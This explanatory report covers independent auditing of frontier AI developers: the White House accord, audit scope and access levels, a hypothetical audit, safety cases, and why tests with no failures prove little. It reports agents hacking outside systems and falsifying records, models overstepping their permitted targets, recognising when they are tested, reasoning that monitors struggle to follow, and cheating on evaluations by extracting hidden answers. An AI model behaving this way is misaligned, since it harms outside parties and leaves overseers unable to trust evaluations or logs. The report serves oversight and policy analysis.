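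The accord added little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised in September to take in outside evaluators. For Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, a public commitment to outside audits was a bigger step, especially for Zuckerberg and Musk, who had fought the May draft of the executive order. A voluntary start also gives companies and auditors time to learn what works before Congress legislates.

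Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, called the accord encouraging but saw a critical gap. It calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A firm that helped design the controls it now reviews may not be objective, and customers may take a narrow finding as approval of the whole system even if serious risks lie outside the review's scope.

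Desai also says that when an auditor finds something serious, the developer may dispute the finding or try to narrow it, and the auditor has to be able to stand by the evidence. The accord's internal team and board committee can't fix a problem if the worst of it was cut from the report before they saw it. Nothing in the accord protects an auditor who refuses to soften a report and loses the contract.

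Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as Desai's article discloses, and would probably win business if companies had to use firms with formal qualifications. Her remedies, which include minimum qualifications and independent review of auditors' work, therefore warrant more caution than her diagnosis, which anyone can confirm by reading the accord. The remedies could also exclude capable nonprofits if the rules favoured established firms.

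### What the companies have done since

In November OpenAI began the first phase of assessments by evaluators working inside the company. This is the most concrete step by any signatory since September, and OpenAI could reasonably count it towards its promise under the accord. But OpenAI had committed to these assessments more than two weeks before the White House meeting, to match a commitment by Anthropic, so it might well have begun them without an accord.

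No other signatory is known to have announced an auditor under the accord by early December. Two months is a short time to find a suitable firm and negotiate access, so this is not yet evidence of bad faith. But because the accord sets no deadline, Meta or Google could spend a year choosing an auditor without being late.

The companies also have to meet to agree on standards, and how they do this may matter more than how quickly each hires someone. The accord could become a demanding standard without legislation if they adopt the practices of the most careful company, but if each company can veto whatever it finds inconvenient, the result will probably be close to what the least careful one already does.

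### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Its other leaders include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

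The name comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on the day of the accord. It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", which is presumably why CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. The government's term has the same legal definition as AI until Congress adopts a new one, so a federal document about Super Intelligence may concern a simple program that sorts job applications.

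The task force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters. It will also look at how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how officials could respond better using their existing powers. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. Trump has separately asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks.

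Kupor, one of its leaders, told CNBC on 12 October that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He said that officials would not simply wait for companies to report that they had complied. This goes further than the accord, which gives the government no role in checking anything, and is somewhat closer to the position of the reformers, who want someone other than the company to be able to question an audit.

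Kupor did not say who would do the verifying. The FTC has lawyers and subpoenas but would need technical specialists, CAISI's testers have little money, and the NSA's part in the June order is limited to hacking. He also cited product-liability law as a way to hold developers responsible. That law can compensate people after an accident, but it would not give an official a reason to visit a company beforehand. He opposed slowing AI development in general, arguing that other countries would carry on.

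Clayton may also let companies set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. He knows this model from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. American stockbrokers belong to a private body that writes rules for them, inspects their firms and can fine or expel them.

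That body has power because federal law requires most brokers to join it and the SEC supervises it and must approve most of its rules. An AI body that companies could leave at will would have much less power over its members. It might still be useful for writing the common standards that the accord lacks, and could write them faster than an agency. The administration would almost certainly have to ask Congress for a law to make membership compulsory.

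## What an audit would need to check

Whoever writes common standards for AI audits, whether an agency or a body of companies, will first have to decide what auditors examine. Under the January proposal by Brundage and colleagues, auditors would look for four kinds of risk in a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance.

### Four kinds of risk

Brundage and colleagues limit the scope of audits to harms that people can link directly to what a company did or failed to do. One kind is deliberate misuse, as when criminals or governments use a model for cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or mass disinformation. Another is unintended behaviour, when a model does something neither its developer nor its users wanted, from deleting important files to escaping human control. The July attack on Hugging Face counts as unintended behaviour, even though it was a hack, because nobody told the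 agents to carry it out.

Information security covers theft of model weights or customer data, and sabotage of the models. The last category, "emergent social phenomena", covers harms from the way people and AI systems interact, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, chatbot-induced psychosis, or encouragement of self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues compared their list of four categories with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. The categories covered every case except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or didn't cause very significant harm. This is only moderately reassuring, because the database can't include failures that companies kept secret.

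The list of harms leaves out broader changes to society, such as people losing skills as they hand work over to AI. These changes may matter more than many of the harms on the list, but an auditor who visits one company can't do much about them.

### Where auditors would look

The digital systems include the models and the software around them, such as filters, login checks and the tools a model can use. For hardware, an auditor would check how many chips the company has, who can access them and what runs on them. Governance covers who makes decisions about safety, how the company responds to incidents and whether its staff cut corners.

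A safety auditor can examine a company's hardware to check the company's other claims. For example, the auditor can compare the company's list of training runs with records of what the chips were doing. A mismatch could mean that the company is hiding a run or has lost track of its own work.

Knowing how a company is governed also helps an auditor decide how far to trust its documents. If a team wrote a risk assessment under pressure to meet a release date, the auditor should read it more sceptically.

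### Why testing one released model can mislead

An auditor who assesses a model correctly can still be wrong about the company that developed it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole.

A developer has many models besides the one it sells, including early versions, research models and copies customised for particular clients. An auditor who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol as customers used it in July would have learned little about the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

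Internal use can also reveal problems that release tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught, and the company paused access while it built better tests and monitoring. A model that works persistently on a long task has more opportunities to do something unwanted than it has in a short test.

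OpenAI acknowledged in August that developing and testing models inside the company becomes riskier as the models become more capable. Yet its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which takes its definitions of covered models from Californian and European law, applies to internally deployed models only "in some cases". An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI followed that framework could miss much of what happens before a release.

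Even an audit of the right model can go out of date when the company gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues also warn that components that are safe on their own can be unsafe when combined. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but do the same work when software breaks it into many innocent-looking steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe.

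Security can similarly mislead auditors, because a company may guard its public product well but leave its model weights or research files exposed. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Testing a model also would not have shown that OpenAI's on-call staff let a troubled run continue on 27 June.

Auditing a whole company takes longer and costs more than auditing part of it, and an auditor with too much to cover may examine all of it superficially. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit can focus on one part of a company, as long as the report explains how that part relates to the rest.

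### A checklist for auditors

Since July, OpenAI has published rules specific enough for an outsider to test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the company's new limits on access and its deadlines for responding to alerts. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says it trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

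The table adapts some of these claims and adds others that any frontier developer might make.

| Item | Claim | Evidence to ask for | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of test environments | Models in training and testing can't reach the internet | A list of all environments, including contractors'; network settings; the auditor's own attempts to get out | A route out, or an environment missing from the list |
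| Limits on agents' permissions | Agents have only the permissions their task requires | Every account, password and shared service an agent can reach; logs of their use | An agent can use a password it doesn't need, or contact agents it should work apart from |
| Monitoring coverage | The company monitors all internal use of models with tools | Computing records to compare with the monitor's records; staged misbehaviour | The monitor missed a job, or a staged case raised no alert |
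| Protection of model weights | Only certain staff can copy the weights | The location of every copy; access logs; an attempt to steal a dummy file | An unlisted copy, or a theft that nobody notices |
| Dangerous-capability thresholds | The model is below the company's threshold for severe harm | Raw test results; the exact version tested; how hard testers tried | The results don't support the claim, or the company uses a stronger version than it tested |
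| Who can halt a run | A run pauses if nobody answers an urgent alert | Records of past alerts and pauses; an unannounced drill | The run continues, or on-call staff need permission from someone who wants the results |
| Incident reporting | The company reports serious incidents by its own deadlines | Internal alerts and case files to compare with published reports | A serious case with no report and no recorded reason for the delay |
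| Past findings | The company has fixed what earlier audits found | Records of the changes; a repeat of the original test, with variations | The old weakness still works, or the same weakness exists elsewhere |

Several rows depend on a complete list of the company's models, test environments or copies of the weights. A company might monitor every job on its list and still miss a dangerous one that nobody had listed. An auditor should therefore build the list from several sources, such as computing records, cloud bills and contractors' files, before testing any item on it.

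Monitoring is also expensive. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's system adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. A company could save money by monitoring fewer jobs, which is a good reason for an outsider to check what share it monitors.

The capability thresholds are probably the hardest item to audit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Nobody can test for that directly, so testers measure skills that might contribute to it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a test for biological weapons may instead measure general knowledge of microbiology, and that a hacking exercise may only measure skill at puzzles. An auditor would have to judge whether the test measured the right skill, as well as whether the company scored it correctly.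 The Forum suggests repeating tests with results close to a threshold, where a small mistake could change the conclusion.

Records also need protection because AI agents can write false entries, as OpenAI's did in July. In MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Bill Wright of Everpure, a data storage company with a commercial interest in the matter, recommended keeping locked-down copies.

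### An audit of one promise

The signatories of the White House accord promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor could check whether they have kept this promise.

The auditor would first work out what the promise covers. OpenAI intended its agents to hack in July, but only into practice targets, so "unintended" should mean anything outside a written list of what a model may access. "Technical systems" should include the company's own, because agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems. "Models" should include those the company never plans to release.

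It is less clear whether failed attempts count as incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that a company should record an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. The accord's wording doesn't require this, but an auditor should still count attempts separately, because a model that keeps trying may eventually succeed.

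An auditor cannot prove that a company's models have never hacked anything, but can narrow that promise to two claims. The first is that the company has identified every case in the past six months in which a model accessed something not on the list. The second is that the company's controls would stop or detect another such case.

The auditor would next need a standard, and would start with the company's own rules because the accord requires only that controls operate "as intended". OpenAI, for example, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If a company had no comparable rule, the auditor would record that as the first adverse finding.

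Suppose the company ran 40,000 jobs with tool-using models in those six months. The auditor checks that number against computing records and finds that 300 of the jobs were hacking tests with some safeguards switched off. The auditor examines all 300, because they carry the most risk, and a random sample of several hundred others. The auditor should choose the sample, since METR got a less complete picture from the transcripts OpenAI had picked. A random sample will probably catch a common problem but could easily miss a rare one.

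For each job, the auditor compares what the model had permission to access with what the network logs show it accessed. The model's own account isn't enough, because agents can falsify it. The auditor also rereads alerts that staff dismissed as harmless. In an audit of OpenAI, that step would have led the auditor to the decision of 27 June.

The auditor then runs live tests. It tries to contact a harmless server of its own from inside a test environment. It also feeds 20 staged examples of misbehaviour into the monitoring system, some on a Sunday night, and times the response. The auditor should use only its own targets, because outside testers have been involved in several of the incidents that audits are supposed to prevent.

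In a hypothetical audit, the monitor catches 18 of the 20 examples in time. The two it misses are in a contractor-run environment that nobody has connected to the monitor. The auditor also finds that in March a model used a password it had found to read files on another company's server, and that staff dismissed the alert.

The auditor should state plainly that the company broke its promise in March and that its monitoring does not cover the contractor's environment. Reporting only the monitor's 90% score would be accurate but would hide both problems. The auditor should also explain why staff dismissed the alert, because better software won't help if the people on call don't understand what they are looking at or don't feel able to stop a run.

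To fix this, the company would replace the stolen password, search its other jobs for similar access, and suspend work in the contractor's environment until it had connected the monitor. It would also have to tell the business whose files the model read. The auditor would then repeat the failed tests, with some changes so that the company couldn't pass by fixing only the original examples, and would keep the finding open until the company passed.

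### Safety cases

An audit like this produces separate findings, and a developer can use a safety case to explain how the evidence fits together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

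A developer might argue that a training run won't damage anyone else's computers because the model can't reach them, because staff would notice and halt the run if it did, and because the model's training gives it no reason to try. The developer would need to provide evidence for each claim and state the assumptions behind it. A reviewer would look for the weakest step in the argument. For example, if agents could use one software store both to reach the internet and to tamper with the monitor, a single break-in could defeat two safeguards that the developer had counted separately.

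OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for this documentation. It conceded that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in more complex ways with each new level of capability.

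The documents would cover how the developer trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors what it does. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the recommendations include checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, tracking whether models recognise when someone is testing them, and keeping records of agents' activity that nobody can change.

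OpenAI also wants someone to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team would have to answer it. The reviewers would include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the training run, as the financial reporter 卜 explained in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Auditors would get enough access to check the safety case, though 卜 does not say whether they would come from outside the company. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

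The automatic pause would not have helped on 27 June, because staff responded to the alert and decided that the run could continue. Another OpenAI guideline might have helped. Under it, the company should be ready to pause every run that depends on a safety case if someone finds a problem that could invalidate that case. A safety case for the July tests would presumably have assumed that each agent worked alone, and the message board that staff found on 27 June showed that this was false. The staff on call would then have had a written reason to stop, although they would still have had to recognise that it applied.

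The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. By November OpenAI was also requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. Mowshowitz called the guidelines a good list to aim for but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that listing known risks one by one can leave out risks nobody has thought of. He would also like the board and the technical staff to have vetoes, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

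On 1 December, ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted common rules for all leading developers. Each would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models exceeded an agreed level of capability. OpenAI suggested first checking how well people can monitor a model, but it did not specify the capability level or how a developer would pass the check.

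### Whether to include social harms

Most rules and commitments for frontier AI focus on disasters. Brundage and colleagues found that company policies and the European code of practice cover emergent social harms only partly, and that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not cover them at all. The White House accord also omits them. One suicide encouraged by a chatbot would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, although the company says its wider safeguards also address smaller harms.

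The main argument for including social harms is that they result from companies' choices and people are already suffering from them. An audit that praised a company's hacking tests but ignored thousands of distressed users would give a distorted picture of its safety. An auditor who already has access to training decisions and incident records could also use them to look for these harms.

Checking how a chatbot treats vulnerable people calls for different skills, since an expert in network security may know nothing about teenage mental health. Auditors would probably also need to read private conversations. Adding this work to an audit that already covers weapons, theft and runaway agents could leave less time for each subject.

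Separate audits would avoid some of these problems. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, endorsed a California bill that would require independent audits of companion chatbots used by children and teenagers, while asking Congress for different rules on frontier safety. This division seems sensible because each audit could have its own experts. However, neither an audit limited to catastrophes nor one limited to children would cover an adult who becomes dependent on a chatbot, so someone would still have to take responsibility for such cases.

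### Whether auditors should judge the rules themselves

The other disagreement over scope is whether an auditor should only check that a company follows its rules, as the White House accord implies, or also judge whether those rules are good enough, as Brundage and colleagues want.

Those who favour the narrower job have a reasonable case. Two competent auditors should agree on whether a monitor raised an alert within 30 minutes, because that is a matter of fact. But experts may disagree about whether 30 minutes is fast enough, since that depends on how quickly a model can do damage. If the auditor's opinion decided that question, an unelected private firm would in effect be setting safety policy for a company, or for the whole industry.

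An auditor who can't comment on the rules would have to pass a company that allowed itself 30 days to respond to an incident. The attack on Hugging Face in July lasted more than two days, so a response within an hour might have prevented most of the damage. A faster model might need much less time to carry out such an attack. An auditor could report separately on whether the company followed its rules and whether those rules are adequate, so readers could see which conclusions rest on facts and which on professional judgment. The company or a regulator would then decide whether to change the rule.

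Agreed standards would make this easier for auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, made a related criticism of the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. It argued that OpenAI presented the framework as a list of obligations, but that requirements such as third-party audits depended on earlier steps the company had not spelled out.

The first outside assessments under OpenAI's embedded programme are narrower than what either side means by an audit. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will look at whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will assess the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training.

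These projects are useful and address difficult research questions about OpenAI's models, but Mowshowitz points out that none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check would be more routine work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also called the projects' scopes very narrow, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

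## How much access auditors need and how far their findings can be trusted

The access a company gives an outside assessor limits what the assessor can conclude. Someone who has spent three weeks sending prompts to a model will know something about the model, but not who in the company is allowed to restart a suspended test. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on evidence instead of the company's word.

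### The four assurance levels

An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditor sends prompts to several versions of the model, can switch some safety filters on and off, and can read the model's reasoning trace, which is the working it writes out before it answers. The company also supplies an organisation chart, a summary of its safeguards and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditor accepts most of this without checking it. The auditor might then report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor can't say whether staff do what the documents describe, whether the company has other models, or whether anyone hid anything. Brundage and colleagues admit that this wouldn't qualify as an audit under some industries' standards.

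METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June was roughly at this level. OpenAI gave METR (2026) the finished model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning traces and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. Many evaluators have to hurry even at this level. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

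An AAL-2 audit takes months and covers the company's practices as well as one or more of its systems. The auditor interviews staff from several departments and reviews samples of logs, records of how the company allocated computing power, records of past incidents, and papers on important decisions. The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. Such an audit could establish that the company followed its own release rules for a particular model. It should catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that the sampled records are typical and that nobody is actively lying. METR's August inquiry at OpenAI had some features of AAL-2, including transcripts and staff interviews, but it was much shorter and narrower.

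At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years and may examine any system, document or decision. Software continuously monitors training runs and releases, and the company keeps records of its computing that outsiders can verify cryptographically. The auditor could then state that the company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. This conclusion would still depend on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

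At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat. Several separately chosen teams make unannounced inspections, take some chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to anyone who reports hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues base this level on arms control because they think the United States and China might one day need to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Even these auditors would have to trust that nobody had compromised the chips before delivery or invented a trick that the system's designers had not foreseen.

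Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the best of current practice, as the minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading developers, and in January they thought it could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible in January, but they guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

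Their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. A company the size of Google could easily pay any of these sums, but skilled people and the company's consent are harder to get.

### What auditors need to see

The table lists the main kinds of access, what an auditor can learn from each, and why a company might hesitate to grant it.

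| Access | What the auditor can learn | Why a company might hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| The model, through prompts | What it does under set conditions, with and without its safeguards | Versions without safeguards are dangerous if they leak |
| The model's internals | Whether it has abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out | A thief could copy the weights |
| Training records | Which behaviour the company rewarded, and whether the model practised on the test | They contain valuable trade secrets |
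| Computing logs | Whether the company has models or training runs it didn't mention | They reveal its plans to competitors |
| Governance papers | Who approved a release, and which objections they overruled | A court might later want them too |
| Interviews | How daily practice differs from the written policy | Staff may say things that managers would rather they didn't |

Testing a model with prompts alone can underestimate its abilities. An auditor who can also retrain the model slightly or examine its internal activity has a better chance of finding an ability that the company's safety training has hidden but not removed. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test versions without safeguards, to see how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed.

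Documents can also be less useful than they look. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. An alert log could show that OpenAI staff decided on 27 June to let the test continue, but an auditor would have to ask them whether they felt free to stop it.

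To protect secrets, auditors who work off site can use laptops that the company monitors. A secure test environment can protect both sides by stopping the auditor from taking the model and the company from watching the tests and training its next model to pass them. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tried software for this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using chips with a protected area for sensitive data. Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

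If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as accountants may when a client withholds records. Companies would then gain much less by refusing, provided the public can read the conclusion.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June report. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

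Under the plan in Amodei's September essay, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from its evaluators' reports, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that this already concedes too much. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An auditor can reduce the problem by stating publicly whether the cuts affected any conclusion, as METR did in August.

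### What clean test runs can rule out

Even with full access, an auditor can run a test only a limited number of times. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of all runs, and the runs don't affect one another, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By a common convention, an auditor who sees no misbehaviour in *n* runs treats any higher rate as excluded with 95% confidence.

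After 300 clean runs, the bound is therefore about 1%. A model that misbehaved in 1% of runs would still produce 300 clean ones almost 5% of the time, so 300 clean runs are just enough to reject a 1% rate by the conventional standard, but not a 0.9% rate. At a 1% rate, the company in the hypothetical audit described earlier, which runs 40,000 jobs in six months, would have 400 incidents in that time. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean runs.

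A small test could easily miss a real problem. The UK institute, AISI, says in its *Incident Report* that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If that were the true rate, an auditor would have about an 18% chance of seeing no such action in 20 runs, and about a 1.4% chance in 50 runs.

Those odds combine results from seven models that behaved very differently. AISI's figures imply that nine of the ten bad runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 runs of that model. At that 21% rate, a 20-run audit would miss the problem less than 1% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had one bad run in 35. If that were its true rate, a 20-run audit would miss the problem 56% of the time, and a 50-run audit 23% of the time. But a single bad run is very weak evidence of the true rate, and the data are compatible with anything from less than 0.1% to about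 15%.

An auditor who finds a failure is in a stronger position than one who finds none, because a single confirmed case disproves a claim that the model never behaves that way.

### Why real tests are weaker than the formula

The formula assumes that runs are independent. AISI's runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. If 300 runs consisted of 30 groups of ten, and the runs in each group always succeeded or failed together, the auditor would have only 30 independent observations and the bound would be about 10%. OpenAI's agents in July are an extreme case, since hundreds of them joined the attack after exchanging messages. Tests of one agent at a time might not have revealed how they would behave together.

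The test conditions also have to resemble the conditions the auditor wants to know about. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve within its scope. The 8.2% therefore isn't an estimate of how often these models misbehave for ordinary customers. A test can also understate misbehavior if it leaves out the obstacles that lead an agent to break rules.

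Finally, someone has to recognise a failure when it happens. If reviewers notice only half of the bad runs, 300 apparently clean runs put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 2% instead of 1%. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so its first clue came from its general security monitoring, which detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from.

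A percentage from one test can therefore be a poor guide to the next. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its permitted targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship, did so 0% of the time. How reassuring the 0% is depends on the number of runs. Twenty runs without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%.

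AISI got a very different result when it tested an early version of Astra in a simulated network with hacking filters off. The model attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported. This result and the earlier one may both be correct, since they come from different tasks and settings, but neither measures how often Astra will overstep in a customer's own office.

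### Models that recognise a test

These calculations also depend on a model behaving the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In June, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason extensively about its test environment. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, found signs that Astra recognised the test in 41.1% of samples when set to reason at length, according to Forkast. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation for Astra that this limits what its alignment tests can show.

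A model may recognise a test without behaving better because of it. But suppose that a model recognised the test in a random 41.1% of runs and always behaved well in those. Then only about 177 of 300 clean runs would be informative, and the upper bound on its misbehaviour rate would rise from 1% to 1.7%. That would be tolerable, but if the model recognised exactly those tests that tempted it to misbehave, no number of clean runs would help.

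In August, Transluce reported an experiment that gave frontier models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers, after longer and more critical reasoning, when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. In newer models, "that's actually no longer visible", said Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

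Chiodo proposes observing the model without cues that it is being watched, for instance by sampling its ordinary work. Steinhardt is sceptical because this finds problems only after they have occurred. Auditors could reasonably both test the model and sample its work, since a large gap between its behaviour in the two settings would itself be an important finding.

Some researchers are more alarmed. NPR reports that Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote of AI models that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test setting. But he also sees strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't doing so to pursue a long-term goal. Evaluations produced that limited but valuable conclusion.

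### Reasoning traces that are harder to read

Investigators of the July attack relied heavily on reasoning traces. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who called reading them one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct what had happened. Network logs could show the break-in, but METR needed the traces to work out the agents' motive.

Reasoning traces are getting worse as a source of evidence. In mid-2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a paper that called them a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo. When Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well people and monitoring software can follow a model's reasoning. Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"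 has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI said that models of Astra's class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. But it said most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that it had seen no sign of the model concealing messages in innocent-looking text. It also reported that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

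The design of future models could make auditing harder. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" architecture, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. This could let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were more worried about other companies copying the technique than about Astra itself.

Auditors would still be able to examine the model's actions. Forkast reports that Astra's misbehaviour was easier to detect from its actions alone than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Actions may be enough to establish whether an agent used a password it shouldn't have, but they're less useful for distinguishing a clumsy mistake from a deliberate attempt, or for catching a plan before the agent acts on it.

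In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but took some comfort from how openly it did so, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection. Astra appears to have fewer bad tendencies and is harder to monitor. OpenAI may have trained a better-behaved model, but an auditor with access only to the finished model would struggle to tell whether it had.

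### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR also could not reliably measure how capable GPT-5.6 Sol is. METR usually reports a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the AI agent completes half the time, not how long the agent can keep running.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the final test would check. METR's result depended on how it scored such attempts:

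| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and the top of the middle interval is nearly six years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Each treatment also measures something slightly different. A customer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, while someone worried about hacking might count it as a kind of success, because a model that can steal the answers has shown a skill that matters.

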